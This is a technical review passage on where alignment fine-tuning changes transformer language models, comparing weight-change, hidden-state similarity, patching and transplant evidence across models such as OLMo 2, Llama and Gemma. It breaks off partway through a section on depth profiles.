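# Which layers and components change during alignment fine-tuning

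## What does alignment fine-tuning change inside a model, and how is the change located?

Alignment fine-tuning is the part of training that turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. In pretraining, a neural network learns a single task, predicting the next piece of text, from trillions of words. The resulting *base model* tends to continue a document rather than answer a question. Developers then adjust the network's numerical parameters, or weights, using a far smaller set of example conversations, judgements and graded attempts. They usually label the resulting *tuned model* "instruct" or "chat" when they release it.

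The base and fine-tuned models have the same layout, so researchers can ask whether they differ in early, middle or late layers, and in which kinds of component. The answer is useful to engineers who want to train fewer parameters or merge several tuned models into one. It is also relevant to the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining and that alignment selects a style and format. The answer also matters because a model can represent something correctly yet answer wrongly. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes this gap as a central concern for assessing the honesty of language models.

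### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. Such a model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up a vector for each one in a table of token embeddings. That vector is the start of the *residual stream*, a running vector at each token position to which every later block adds its output. The blocks come in layers, each with one attention block and one MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward block). Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, write the work of layer *l* as two additions, where Z holds one row per token position:

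Z′ₗ = Zₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(Norm(Zₗ₋₁))

Zₗ = Z′ₗ + MLPₗ(Norm(Z′ₗ))

Attention moves information between positions through parallel heads, each with four matrices. The query and key matrices produce vectors whose match determines how strongly a position draws on each earlier position. The value matrix determines what information it takes from them, and the output matrix converts the result into a vector that the head adds to the residual stream. No position can draw on a later one, so the model produces its answer at the last position, using the information attention has moved there.

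The MLP block works on each position separately. In the common gated design, the gate and up matrices expand the position's vector into a larger set of hidden units, and the down matrix maps those units back to the width of the residual stream. A "neuron" is one hidden unit together with its column in the gate matrix, its column in the up matrix and its row in the down matrix.

Before each block, a normalization step rescales the residual vector and multiplies each dimension by a learned gain. Some architectures also add learned constants, called biases, after a matrix multiplication. The output head turns the last residual vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores become next-token probabilities.

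The parts differ greatly in size. Meta's openly released 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, 14,336 hidden units per MLP block, and 32 attention heads that share 8 sets of keys and values, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists the exact vocabulary size of Llama-3.1-8B as 128,256 tokens. Together, these dimensions give a total of 8.03 billion parameters.

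| Component of Llama-3.1-8B | Parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MLP blocks (gate, up, down) | 5.64 billion | 70.2% |
| Attention blocks (query, key, value, output) | 1.34 billion | 16.7% |
| Token embeddings | 0.53 billion | 6.5% |
| Output head | 0.53 billion | 6.5% |
| Normalization gains | 0.27 million | 0.003% |

This model has no bias terms in its attention or MLP blocks. The 1B and 3B models in the same family use a single matrix as both embedding table and output head, so changing one also changes the other.

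The MLP blocks hold about 4.2 times as many parameters as the attention blocks, which affects how to interpret measurements of total change. If tuning moved every weight by the same amount, the overall distance moved (the square root of the summed squared changes) would still be about twice as large for the MLPs.

### The stages of tuning

*Instruction tuning*, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model on example prompts paired with desired responses. As in pretraining, the model learns to assign higher probability to each token given the tokens before it, but developers commonly compute the loss only on the response tokens.

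*Preference tuning* trains a model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO needs no separate model to score responses.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes answers, each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a second model trained to predict people's preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a check, such as whether the final number in a mathematics answer is right.

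Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an example of how much data pretraining and fine-tuning can use. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), its 7B base model was pretrained on a mix of 6 trillion tokens. The conversational version then goes through SFT on about 2.2 million examples, DPO on about 260,000 pairs, and reinforcement learning.

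### Why the two models can be compared weight by weight

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so neuron 500 of layer 10 in the tuned model started as neuron 500 of layer 10 in the base model. Each entry of the difference Δθ = θ(tuned) − θ(base) is therefore the change in one weight. Subtracting the weights of two networks that started from different random weights isn't useful, because the networks may compute much the same thing with their neurons in a different order.

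Tuning could still rotate the coordinates of the residual stream. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) tested for this in five base/tuned pairs. It measured *upstream dependence*, which is how much the effect of tuned late layers relies on input from the tuned model's own earlier layers. Upstream dependence averaged 1.609 logits without correcting for rotation and 1.615 after fitting the best rotation of one model's states onto the other's, so no global rotation was distorting the comparison. Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint (a saved state of the model during or after training) directly to the upper layers of another. As a check, he swapped only the embeddings, or only the final normalization and output head. The models' sensitivity score on his judgement tasks stayed within 0.05 of the unmixed model's in 15 of 16 cases, and the largest shift was 0.12.

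### Six kinds of evidence

Some researchers measure **weight change**, or how far fine-tuning moves each layer's parameters. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) defines it in a typical way, as the square root of the sum of squared differences between a layer's tuned and base weights. The paper's sum covers only the four attention matrices, so it leaves out the MLPs, which hold about 70% of the parameters in a model like Llama-3.1-8B. Other researchers divide by the size of the base weights, which can change the ranking of layers. Neither version measures the effect on the model's output, which may be small even when the weight change is large.

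To measure **representation similarity**, the researcher feeds the same text to both models and compares their hidden states layer by layer, for example by the cosine of the angle between them or by CKA, a similarity score unaffected by rotations. Since the residual stream carries every earlier change forward, the state after layer 30 can differ greatly even if layer 30 has the same weights in both models.

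**Layerwise decoding** shows at which layer a prediction forms. Its best-known version, the *logit lens*, applies the model's output head to the hidden state of a middle layer, as if the network ended there.

These are all observations, so to find out which changes are enough to alter behaviour, researchers intervene with **activation patching** or **layer transplants**. Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one model's run with the state from another run or another model and measures the effect on the output. A layer transplant copies the weights of one or more layers from one checkpoint into another, then runs the hybrid normally. Layer transplants are also called swaps, grafts or stitches, and Sun and colleagues apply the same idea to single heads and neurons.

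In **restricted tuning**, the researcher freezes most of the network, fine-tunes only some layers or parameter types, and measures how much of the effect of full fine-tuning this reproduces. Many such experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original matrices unchanged and trains a small add-on to each. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, divided a model's layers into five consecutive segments and gave LoRA add-ons to chosen segments while keeping the number of trainable parameters nearly constant. If tuning one part reproduces the behaviour, that part is enough to learn it, but ordinary training of the whole network may still put the behaviour somewhere else.

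### Patching and transplanting in a two-layer example

Activation patching and layer transplants can lead to opposite conclusions about the same layer. For example, a network might have two layers and a single number in its residual stream, which starts at 1. Layer 1 adds nothing in the base model, but after tuning it adds a copy of its input. Tuning leaves layer 2's weights unchanged, so layer 2 adds a copy of its input in both models. In the base model, the stream is still 1 after layer 1 and becomes 2 after layer 2. In the tuned model, it is 2 after layer 1 and 4 after layer 2.

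Suppose we patch what layer 2 adds in the tuned run, which is 2, into the base run. The base model's result rises from 2 to 3, halfway to the tuned result of 4, so layer 2 seems to carry half of the change. But transplanting layer 2's weights into the base model leaves the result at 2, because those weights are the same in both models. Transplanting layer 1's weights produces the full 4. The transplant therefore shows that training changed layer 1, while the patch shows only that the effect of this change passes through layer 2.

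Sun and colleagues built their method on this distinction, since a component can look decisive in patching just because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier layers. In their study of instruction following, weight transplants identified candidate source components in shallow layers, while patching identified attention heads in the middle layers that gather and route the signal.

The two interventions are equivalent when the researcher patches the whole residual stream at every position, since, as Laubrock notes, this amounts to joining one model's lower layers to the other's upper layers. In the example, patching the whole stream after layer 1 also gives 4. Patching is more selective when the researcher exchanges only some positions, such as those of the question but not those of the text under discussion.

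Moving tuned parts into the base model tests whether they are enough to produce a behaviour, while moving base parts into the tuned model tests whether the behaviour depends on the parts they replace. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, did both with the key-value cache, the stored keys and values through which earlier positions influence later ones. They fine-tuned three models on 12 tasks. When a model was tuned to always reply in German, moving its cache into the unmodified model transferred the behaviour, and giving the tuned model the unmodified model's cache mostly removed it. The ability to turn sentences into formal parse trees did not transfer with the cache, so it depended on the fine-tuned weights while the model was generating its output. For step-by-step reasoning on Llama-3.1-8B, either the cache or the weights sufficed, which a test in only one direction would have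 missed. However, the starting models had already been instruction-tuned and the added behaviours were narrow, so the experiment is more useful as an example of the method than as evidence about alignment as a whole.

Any hybrid may also enter a state that neither model would reach by itself. Zhou lists this as a known hazard of patching, along with badly chosen metrics and interventions that activate otherwise dormant pathways.

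### Mixed training stages

Most released tuned models have been through several kinds of training, so subtracting the base model from the final one shows only their combined effect. Zhao and colleagues surveyed common open families and found that the official tuned versions of Llama 2 and 3, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek all combined SFT with some form of preference training. They judged only OLMo 2 and the first Mistral-7B-Instruct to be free of preference training, but this is wrong for OLMo 2. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the OLMo 2 releases as a chain from base through SFT and DPO to Instruct, and Laubrock describes the last step of the 7B version as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Zhao and colleagues describe the OLMo 2 models in their own experiments as SFT versions, so the mistake may affect only the survey.

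Chains of this kind are the best remedy available, because they let researchers compare neighbouring checkpoints. OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 (a tuning of Llama-3.1-8B) each have one. The order of stages varies between models, and Apertus 1.5, another open model, has reinforcement learning before DPO. The SFT stage of Olmo 3 Instruct starts from the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version, so a comparison of base and Instruct-SFT also includes the effects of training on long reasoning traces. A separate line, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, which gives researchers a rare chance to study that stage alone.

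Even a full chain of released checkpoints is not a controlled experiment. Zhou compared seven descendants of Llama-3.1-8B and warns that released models differ in data, objective, update size and training history all at once. Zhou does not attribute the changes between Tülu checkpoints to SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning themselves.

The base model may also have been trained on instruction data before fine-tuning begins. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports deliberately including instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining, a late phase of base-model training on 100 billion selected tokens. Whatever the model learned about following instructions in that phase is already in the base weights, so comparing the base and tuned models won't reveal it.

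### Chat templates

Tuned models normally receive their input in a chat template, which uses special tokens to mark where the user's and assistant's turns begin and end, while base models normally receive plain text. If a researcher gives each model its usual format, the hidden states will differ partly because the inputs differ, not just the weights. Laubrock therefore gave both models the same plain prompt for his main comparisons and labelled every comparison across formats as confounded.

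Using a plain-text prompt has a drawback, because it removes the template tokens, where much of what tuning adds seems to act. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a shared dictionary of features on one middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Of the features specific to the chat model, 40% were active mainly on template tokens. Adding the more chat-specific half of those features at all positions closed about 50% of the gap to the chat model's output over the early tokens of a response. They also ran the chat model's upper layers on the base model's hidden states, replacing only those at template tokens with the chat model's own. This brought the output at least as close to the chat model's, though a good part of the gap remained. Loos and Eberle saw similar jumps at system-prompt and template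 tokens, and point out that these tokens were identical in every training example, which would make them a convenient place for fine-tuning to store a general disposition.

Giving the base model the chat template instead is not always a fair test either. In the Laguna models, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the embeddings of the chat markers start out random and are not trained until midtraining, so they carry no meaning for an earlier checkpoint. In the larger model, they differed enough from ordinary embeddings to destabilize training. The developers fixed this by setting each marker's embedding to the average of those of its component word-pieces and training only the embeddings and output head for 100 steps.

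## Do the last layers change most?

After alignment tuning, a model's hidden states usually differ most from the base model's near the output. The weights also change most there in some experiments, but not in most official releases. The layers that change most may not be the ones that improve the model.

### Measuring weight change

The Frobenius norm of a matrix, written ‖A‖ here, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In this notation, the weight change that Zhao and colleagues compute from the four attention matrices W of layer *l* is:

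Δₗ = √( Σ ‖W(tuned) − W(base)‖² )

This number depends on how many weights the matrices hold and how large those weights were to begin with. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, instead divides each change by the size of the base matrix and averages over all K parameter groups in the layer, including the MLP matrices and normalization gains:

εₗ = (1/K) Σ ‖W(tuned) − W(base)‖ / ‖W(base)‖

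An ε of 0.05 means the parameter groups moved by an average of 5% of their own size. A normalization vector of a few thousand numbers counts as much in this average as an MLP matrix of tens of millions.

Both formulas compare weights entry by entry, so they can show a large change even when the network computes the same function. Wang demonstrated this by shuffling the hidden units in one MLP block of Qwen2.5-1.5B and reordering all three matrices to match. The block's output changed only by rounding error, but the cosine similarity between its weights and the tuned model's fell from about 1.000 to 0.002. Fine-tuning doesn't shuffle neurons, so this problem is mostly theoretical. Rescaling is harder to rule out. If a normalization gain doubles and the weights that receive its output halve, the function is unchanged. Random rescaling of this kind made the Frobenius ratio of the attention matrices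 7 to 23 times larger in the three models Wang tested.

### Measuring hidden-state similarity

The simplest comparison of hidden states is the cosine of the angle between the base state *b* and the tuned state *t* for the same input, averaged over many inputs:

cos(b, t) = (b · t) / (‖b‖ ‖t‖)

Cosine similarity doesn't change if tuning makes every state vector twice as long. It also stays close to 1 when the base and tuned states share one very large component, even if all their other components differ. Mean shift, a companion measure, is the distance between the average base state and the average tuned state. Unlike cosine similarity, it grows with the length of the vectors.

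Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the relations among inputs rather than the states themselves. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024), in *Layer by Layer*, set out the linear version in steps, which for a base and a tuned model are:

1. Run *n* inputs through both models and stack the states from one layer as rows, giving a matrix B for the base model and T for the tuned model.
2. Compute K = BBᵀ and L = TTᵀ. Each is an *n* × *n* table of dot products between every pair of inputs.
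3. Centre both tables, K̃ = JKJ and L̃ = JLJ, where J is the identity matrix minus a matrix whose entries all equal 1/*n*. This has the same effect as subtracting the average state from every state.
4. Compute CKA = tr(K̃L̃) / √( tr(K̃²) · tr(L̃²) ), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

CKA runs from 0 to 1, and equals 1 if the two sets of states differ only by a rotation, a uniform change of scale or a constant shift. Its insensitivity to constant shifts matters for alignment, because tuning might make a model adopt the same assistant manner for every prompt by adding one fixed vector to every hidden state. If tuning did only that, CKA would stay at exactly 1, because centring removes the vector, while the mean shift would equal the vector's length. CKA has other faults, such as its sensitivity to a few directions of high variance.

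### Hidden states diverge most near the output

Zhao and colleagues compared base and SFT checkpoints of OLMo 2 at four sizes (1B, 7B, 13B and 32B), along with Mistral-7B-v0.1 and its instruct version. Their inputs came from seven datasets that included exam questions, Wikipedia text, code problems and instructions. To compute CKA, they sampled 1,000 inputs and averaged the states over all tokens of each input.

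In the 32B model, which has 64 layers, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, a relative depth of about 0.88. It then dropped to about 0.94 at the last layer. The mean shift was below 1 for most of the network but rose to more than 12 over the last five layers. The paper reports the same general pattern across the models.

The drop is modest, since 0.94 is still a high similarity. The mean shift rises much more, but part of that rise may reflect longer vectors. In both the base and the tuned models, the spectral norm, which measures how far the states extend along their strongest direction, rises above 500 in the last fifth of the layers. The same proportional change would therefore produce a much larger mean shift there than in the middle layers.

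The last layers are also unusual before any tuning. In both the base and SFT versions of OLMo2-13B, the effective rank, a measure of how many directions the states spread across, falls from a normalized value of about 0.05 in the middle to less than 0.01 near the output. Zhao and colleagues tried to predict the next token directly from each layer of the 32B model. Accuracy was below 5% for the first 50 layers, then rose above 60% on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects) before falling to 52% at the final layer. So the states diverge in the same region where the network turns its internal representation into a choice of words. To separate the effect of training from that of the architecture, one could change every layer by an equal amount and check whether the late states still diverge most.

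Tuning on a single task also tends to change the later layers more. *Layer by Layer* compares the base Llama 2 7B model with more than 60 copies, each tuned on a different language task. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen found high CKA similarity in the early layers and generally lower similarity in later ones, though this varied widely by task. Similarity was high for sentiment analysis and commonsense questions, and low for translation, summarization and reading comprehension. The late layers may change less when pretraining has already prepared the model for the task. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) also reports the largest CKA changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers in four models tuned on individual tasks.

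The decline isn't always steady. *Comparing representation vectors between llama 2 base and chat*, an informal write-up, compares the two models' directions for behaviours such as sycophancy and power-seeking. Each direction is the average difference between a model's states for answers that show the behaviour and answers that don't. The cosine similarity between the base and chat models' directions started near 1 and fell with depth, but for some behaviours it rose again to about 0.9 around layer 11 of 32. Some concepts may therefore have more similar directions in the middle layers of the two models than in the layers just before them.

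### Similarity depends on the inputs

The same pair of models can look nearly identical or clearly different depending on the input text. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B using nearest neighbours instead of CKA. For each text, they found the ten other texts with the most similar hidden states in each model and counted how many appeared in both lists. With 2,048 texts, chance would give an overlap of about 0.5%.

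On web text, mostly news articles, matching layers of the base and chat models had similar neighbours at every depth. But on prompts from IFEval, a test of instruction following, the similarity was much lower in the later layers. Testing only web text could therefore suggest that tuning had barely changed the representations. Alignment tuning is meant to change how a model responds to requests, so it makes sense that the processing of news articles changed less.

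Wolfram and Schein also tested a range of models on strings of random characters. Early and late layers tended to group these strings by their last few characters, which made those layers similar across models for a superficial reason. A high similarity score can therefore arise simply because both models represent the same obvious feature of the input.

How much each layer appears to change also depends on how researchers represent its hidden states. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared hidden states before and after SFT on four tasks, including mathematics, tool use and a safety dataset. Their cosine similarity stayed above 0.960 throughout. The researchers then passed the same states through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each state as a small set of active features from a large dictionary. For a model trained to judge whether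 one sentence follows from another, the similarity between the active features before and after tuning was 0.874 at layer 7, 0.830 at layer 13 and 0.557 at layer 22.

The raw cosine evidently missed something, though the feature scores may exaggerate the change. A small shift in the underlying state can switch a feature on or off, and the autoencoder was trained before the fine-tuning, so it may describe the tuned states less accurately. The CKA results and the feature scores both suggest more change in deeper layers, but they differ greatly on how much.

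### Weights do not follow one depth pattern

Zhao and colleagues measured weight change in models they had fine-tuned themselves on a separate dataset. In OLMo2-13B, the change was about 0.05 in the early layers and rose after the midpoint to more than 0.10 in the last layer. Layers with a larger weight change also tended to have a lower cosine similarity (r = −0.79). This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because two quantities that both trend with depth will correlate across layers even if neither causes the other.

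This weight curve comes from a different training run than the released SFT models in the CKA comparison. It also covers only the attention matrices, while Sun and colleagues found that MLPs changed more on average than attention in three Llama pairs. The measure is absolute, so it could rise with depth simply because the later matrices started with larger weights.

Wang avoids these three problems by measuring relative change across all the parameter types in a layer, using eight official base/tuned pairs. For each pair, the table gives the average change over all layers and the range from the least to the most changed layer.

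| Base/tuned pair | Layers | Average relative change | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 32 | 0.006 | 0.004–0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 0.011 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.015 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 0.045 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.045 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 0.049 | 0.04–0.08 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.110 | 0.10–0.12 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 0.156 | 0.12–0.17 |

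In Mistral and Qwen, the changes are small and fairly even across layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the most changed layer moved only about a quarter more than the least changed one. Gemma-2-2B contradicts the claim that late layers change most. Its changes are largest in layers 5 to 14, at 0.057 to 0.064, and decline to 0.022 towards the output. Llama-3.2-1B changes most in its first and last layers.

Some of Wang's figures are inconsistent. The Gemma profile goes below the range in the table, and a second table lists Mistral's average as 0.016 rather than 0.006. The exact values are uncertain, but errors of this size wouldn't turn Gemma's falling profile into a rising one. The eight pairs also differ in their training methods, so they can't show why the profiles differ.

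Wang's last-layer result for Llama-3.2-1B is matched by an effect on the model's predictions. Moving only the last layer's weights from their tuned values towards their base values raised the loss on Wikipedia text by up to 2.76 nats, a very large increase. Doing the same to the first layer raised it by about 0.15 nats, and layers 2 to 14 (counting from 0) had almost no effect. In four other pairs of base and tuned models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, no single layer raised the loss by more than 0.0062 nats. However, Wikipedia text is a poor test of assistant behaviour, so a layer with no effect here could still matter for following instructions.

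The Gemma profile also helps to explain the nearest-neighbour result. Wolfram and Schein suggested two reasons why the late-layer states of Gemma-2-9B differ on instructions: the late layers may perform functions that instruction tuning targets, or Google may have trained only those layers. Wang's figures are for the smaller 2B model, but every layer of that model changed, and the late layers changed least. This makes the second explanation unlikely for the Gemma family. It's more plausible that changes in the middle layers accumulate in the residual stream and become most visible in the late layers.

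### The largest changes are not the most useful ones

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape ...*, tested the connection between weight change and performance on a much larger scale. They took 12 base models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters, developed for English, Chinese or Japanese, and fine-tuned them on ten English datasets covering general instructions, code, mathematics and classic language tasks. Of 1,070 training runs, 1,059 succeeded. The main runs used 1,000 examples from each dataset, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA, and they evaluated the resulting models on 12 benchmarks. They left two of the base models out of the main results because of evaluation problems.

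Harada and colleagues found that weight change grew towards the output, as in the OLMo 2 experiment. For each relative depth, they then calculated the Pearson correlation between the size of the weight change and the overall gain in accuracy. The correlation was strongest at a relative depth of about 0.6, where it held across the models, and weaker at both ends. Runs that improved more therefore tended to have larger changes in the middle layers, even though the last layers changed more overall.

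The researchers also correlated the pattern of weight changes between each pair of models, layer by layer, and found the highest correlations in the middle layers too. Since the models have different architectures, the correlations presumably compare the amounts of change across training datasets rather than individual weights. If so, a dataset that causes a large mid-layer change in one model tends to do so in others.

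SFT also affected intrinsic dimension, the number of independent coordinates needed to describe how a set of hidden states varies. The effect was slight in the lower half of the networks, but from a relative depth of 0.6 to the output, intrinsic dimension was sharply higher in the tuned models. This is compatible with the late divergence in CKA.

This correlation does not prove that changes to the middle layers cause the improvement. If every run made the same large change to the last layers, such as teaching the model to answer in the right format, that change could be essential and still not correlate with accuracy, because good and bad runs would share it. Mid-layer change may also partly reflect which data the model received, since general instruction sets such as Alpaca and UltraChat helped on most benchmarks, while the Flan datasets hurt on most of them.

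### Earlier evidence for a transition in the middle

*Layer by Layer*, an earlier paper by a different team from the one behind the OLMo 2 experiments, also drew attention to the middle of the network. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen tuned Llama 2 7B on more than 60 tasks from the Flan collection. They then used CKA to compare this multi-task model's state at the last token of each instruction with that of the single-task specialists described above. A high score means that the multi-task model represents a task much as its specialist does.

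They divided the 32 layers into three groups:

- **Shared layers (1–9):** the multi-task model was often less similar to the specialists than the base model was, which the authors interpret as a more general representation that serves many tasks.
- **Transition layers (10–15):** it became highly similar to all the specialists.
- **Refinement layers (16–32):** it stayed similar to them, though somewhat less so.

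Two other measurements supported the division. From the transition layers onward, the multi-task model's states clustered more distinctly by task than the base model's. They also needed more principal components, or independent directions, to account for 99% of their variation.

The transition layers span relative depths of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, somewhat earlier than the peak of 0.6 in the large SFT study, but the two numbers measure different things and needn't agree. The researchers acknowledge that they could no longer identify a transition zone on seven tasks the model hadn't trained on, so the three-part map may describe how Llama 2 handles familiar Flan tasks rather than how it follows instructions in general. They also used only one model and trained it with LoRA. Using LoRA may matter little, since Harada and colleagues found that LoRA and full fine-tuning produced models with very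 similar output probabilities, although similar outputs don't guarantee similar changes in each layer.

### Transplants and training by segment

Zhao and colleagues tried to establish cause more directly with two interventions on OLMo 2. They first exchanged blocks of layers between the base and SFT models. In the 13B model, replacing the first 20% of layers lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.001, replacing the last 20% lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. They see an inverted U in these results and say the trend is consistent across datasets and models.

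The effects are too small to support a strong conclusion. A gain of 0.003 is three more correct answers per thousand questions. A knowledge exam is also a weak test of where instruction tuning acts, because if the complete base and tuned models score about the same, swapping some of their layers can't show where they differ. The paper attributes the small effects to the limited difference between the two models' representations.

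Their second intervention, the five-segment LoRA experiment, produced larger effects. They tested the tuned models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Model | LoRA in all layers | Best middle setting | First or last segment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 19% | – | 13.5% (last) |
| OLMo2-7B | 28% | 37.5% | – |
| OLMo2-13B | 27% | 30% | 22% (first) |
| OLMo2-32B | 29% | 32% | 25% (first) |

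The 7B result is striking, but the advantage at 13B and 32B is only three points. It's also unclear which part of the 7B model did best. The paper calls the best setting, 01000, "upper-middle", but elsewhere it uses 10000 for the segment nearest the input and 00001 for the one nearest the output. By that convention, 01000 would be the second fifth from the input, a relative depth of 0.2 to 0.4, which is in the lower middle.

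Zhao and colleagues also divided OLMo2-13B more finely, into ten segments, and tested each on ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting toxic statements. Accuracy rose from 0.450 for the first segment to 0.477 for the fifth, then fell to 0.382 for the last. They conclude that the range from 20% to 80% of depth is a broad, stable zone for tuning. Their numbers fit a lower range better, because the segment from 60% to 70% did no better than the first, and the segment from 70% to 80% did worse, at 0.422. On this test, training only the late layers worked worse, while training only the early layers worked nearly as well as training only the middle ones.

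The authors suggest that tuning the middle works better because new information combines with existing features there but overwrites them in the last layers. Their evidence is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The base 13B model had a perplexity of 14.53 on IFEval. It was 14.54 after tuning the middle segment, 14.65 after tuning the last segment and 14.70 after tuning all layers. These differences from the base model are at most about 1%, and IFEval consists of instructions rather than tests of pretrained knowledge. A low perplexity could also mean that the middle segments learned less about this kind of text, so it isn't clear evidence that they preserved more.

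## Do late layers change because of the model or because of the training signal?

Fine-tuning could change hidden states most near the output for several reasons. Training may move the late weights furthest because they are closest to the loss, the error score that training reduces. The late layers may instead hold the features that must change to meet the new objective, in which case they would change most under any training method. Or differences made in early layers may accumulate in the residual stream, so that the late states would differ most even if tuning left the late weights unchanged.

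Training only the late layers makes sense if they hold what needs to change, but the difference seen there may instead have started in earlier layers and accumulated through the network.

### How early changes accumulate

Suppose tuning changes only layer 1 of a four-layer model and shifts that layer's output by 1.0. The other layers keep their base weights, but each increases the shift it receives by 10%.

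| Layer | Did its weights change? | Shift in its output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1.0 |
| 2 | No | 1.1 |
| 3 | No | 1.21 |
| 4 | No | 1.331 |

The hidden states differ most at layer 4, whose weights never changed. Suppose instead that tuning made each of the four layers add a shift of 1.0 in the same direction, and that each layer enlarged the shift it received by 10%. The total shift after each layer would be 1.0, 2.1, 3.31 and about 4.64, so the difference would again grow toward the output even though tuning changed every layer equally.

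Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, gives an exact formula for separating the two contributions. Let K be the base model's state entering a layer, E the difference that has already built up there, F the layer before tuning and F′ the layer after it. The difference leaving the layer is:

E(out) = [F′(K) − F(K)] + [F′(K + E) − F′(K)]

The first bracket is the change that the layer's own new weights create, and the second is the change that the layer carries forward from earlier layers. In the four-layer example, the first bracket is zero in every layer except layer 1.

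Wu also ran an experiment much like the example. He trained Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 48-layer model, to inflect words in seven languages, one language after another. In one version he updated only a memory table, which the model reads at layer 2 to get stored vectors for recent two- and three-token sequences. In another he trained a single LoRA adapter across the network. He then measured drift on mathematics problems as the size of the change in the hidden states divided by the size of the original states.

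| Layer | Drift, memory table only | Drift, LoRA throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 12.8% |
| 12 | 4.3% | 39.5% |
| 24 | 8.6% | 56.6% |
| 36 | 34.5% | 139.5% |
| 48 | 36.4% | 99.7% |

When only the memory table was trained, most of the drift appeared in the last third of the network, more than 20 layers after the table. The output of the feed-forward block in layer 48 differed by 74.5%, even though the block's weights stayed the same. These numbers come from one training seed, but all layers after the table would be frozen with any seed.

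Real networks don't enlarge a shift by a constant 10%, because later layers can cancel a difference as well as amplify it. This is why drift fell between layers 36 and 48 in the LoRA version. *Chaos in reason* (2026) followed a small disturbance to one token's vector through a model with fixed weights. The disturbance grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last ones. The accumulation explanation therefore predicts that early changes will carry through to later layers, but not that they will always peak at the output.

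The position of the normalization step also affects how changes accumulate across layers. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) analyses how much an untrained network's output varies when every layer's parameters change at random. If the network normalizes after each block (Post-LN), the variance grows in proportion to the number of layers. If it normalizes before each block (Pre-LN), as Llama does, the variance grows only with the logarithm of the number of layers, because each new layer contributes a smaller share of the residual stream. Going from 32 to 64 layers would then raise the variance by only about 17%. The analysis assumes the changes are independent, whereas fine-tuning may push many layers in related directions.

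### Do late layers receive larger updates?

Zhao and colleagues found that weight changes increased toward the later layers in their OLMo 2 experiments. They suggest that the training signal may be strongest at the output and weaken as it travels back, so that the bottom layers act almost as if frozen.

The training signal doesn't always weaken as it passes back from late layers to early ones. *NormFormer* (2021) measured gradients, the signals used to update each weight, in 12-layer models at the start of pretraining. Post-LN models had much larger gradients in late layers, as the conjecture requires, but Pre-LN models had larger ones in early layers. Common optimizers such as AdamW also divide each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a layer with small gradients can still receive large updates.

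Wang's measurements of official releases are also evidence against a general rule that later layers change more. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that in 7B models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, update size in the intermediate layers was stable and did not depend on depth. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that nearly all layers had similar proportions of changed weights after DPO or PRIME, a reinforcement learning method. This is weaker evidence about update size because it measures how many weights changed, not how much they changed.

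### Change by depth in 240 training runs

In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) tested the role of update size directly by fine-tuning the same models with and without equal-sized updates across layers. The paper reports 240 runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, including decoder-only transformers, encoders such as BERT (which read text in both directions), and two non-transformers, Mamba and RWKV.

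The training objectives were mostly variations on pretraining. Causal language modelling is ordinary next-token prediction, masked language modelling predicts hidden words, and span denoising restores missing stretches of text. The other two, SimCSE and Barlow Twins, which Billa calls contrastive, train a model to produce matching vectors for two versions of the same input.
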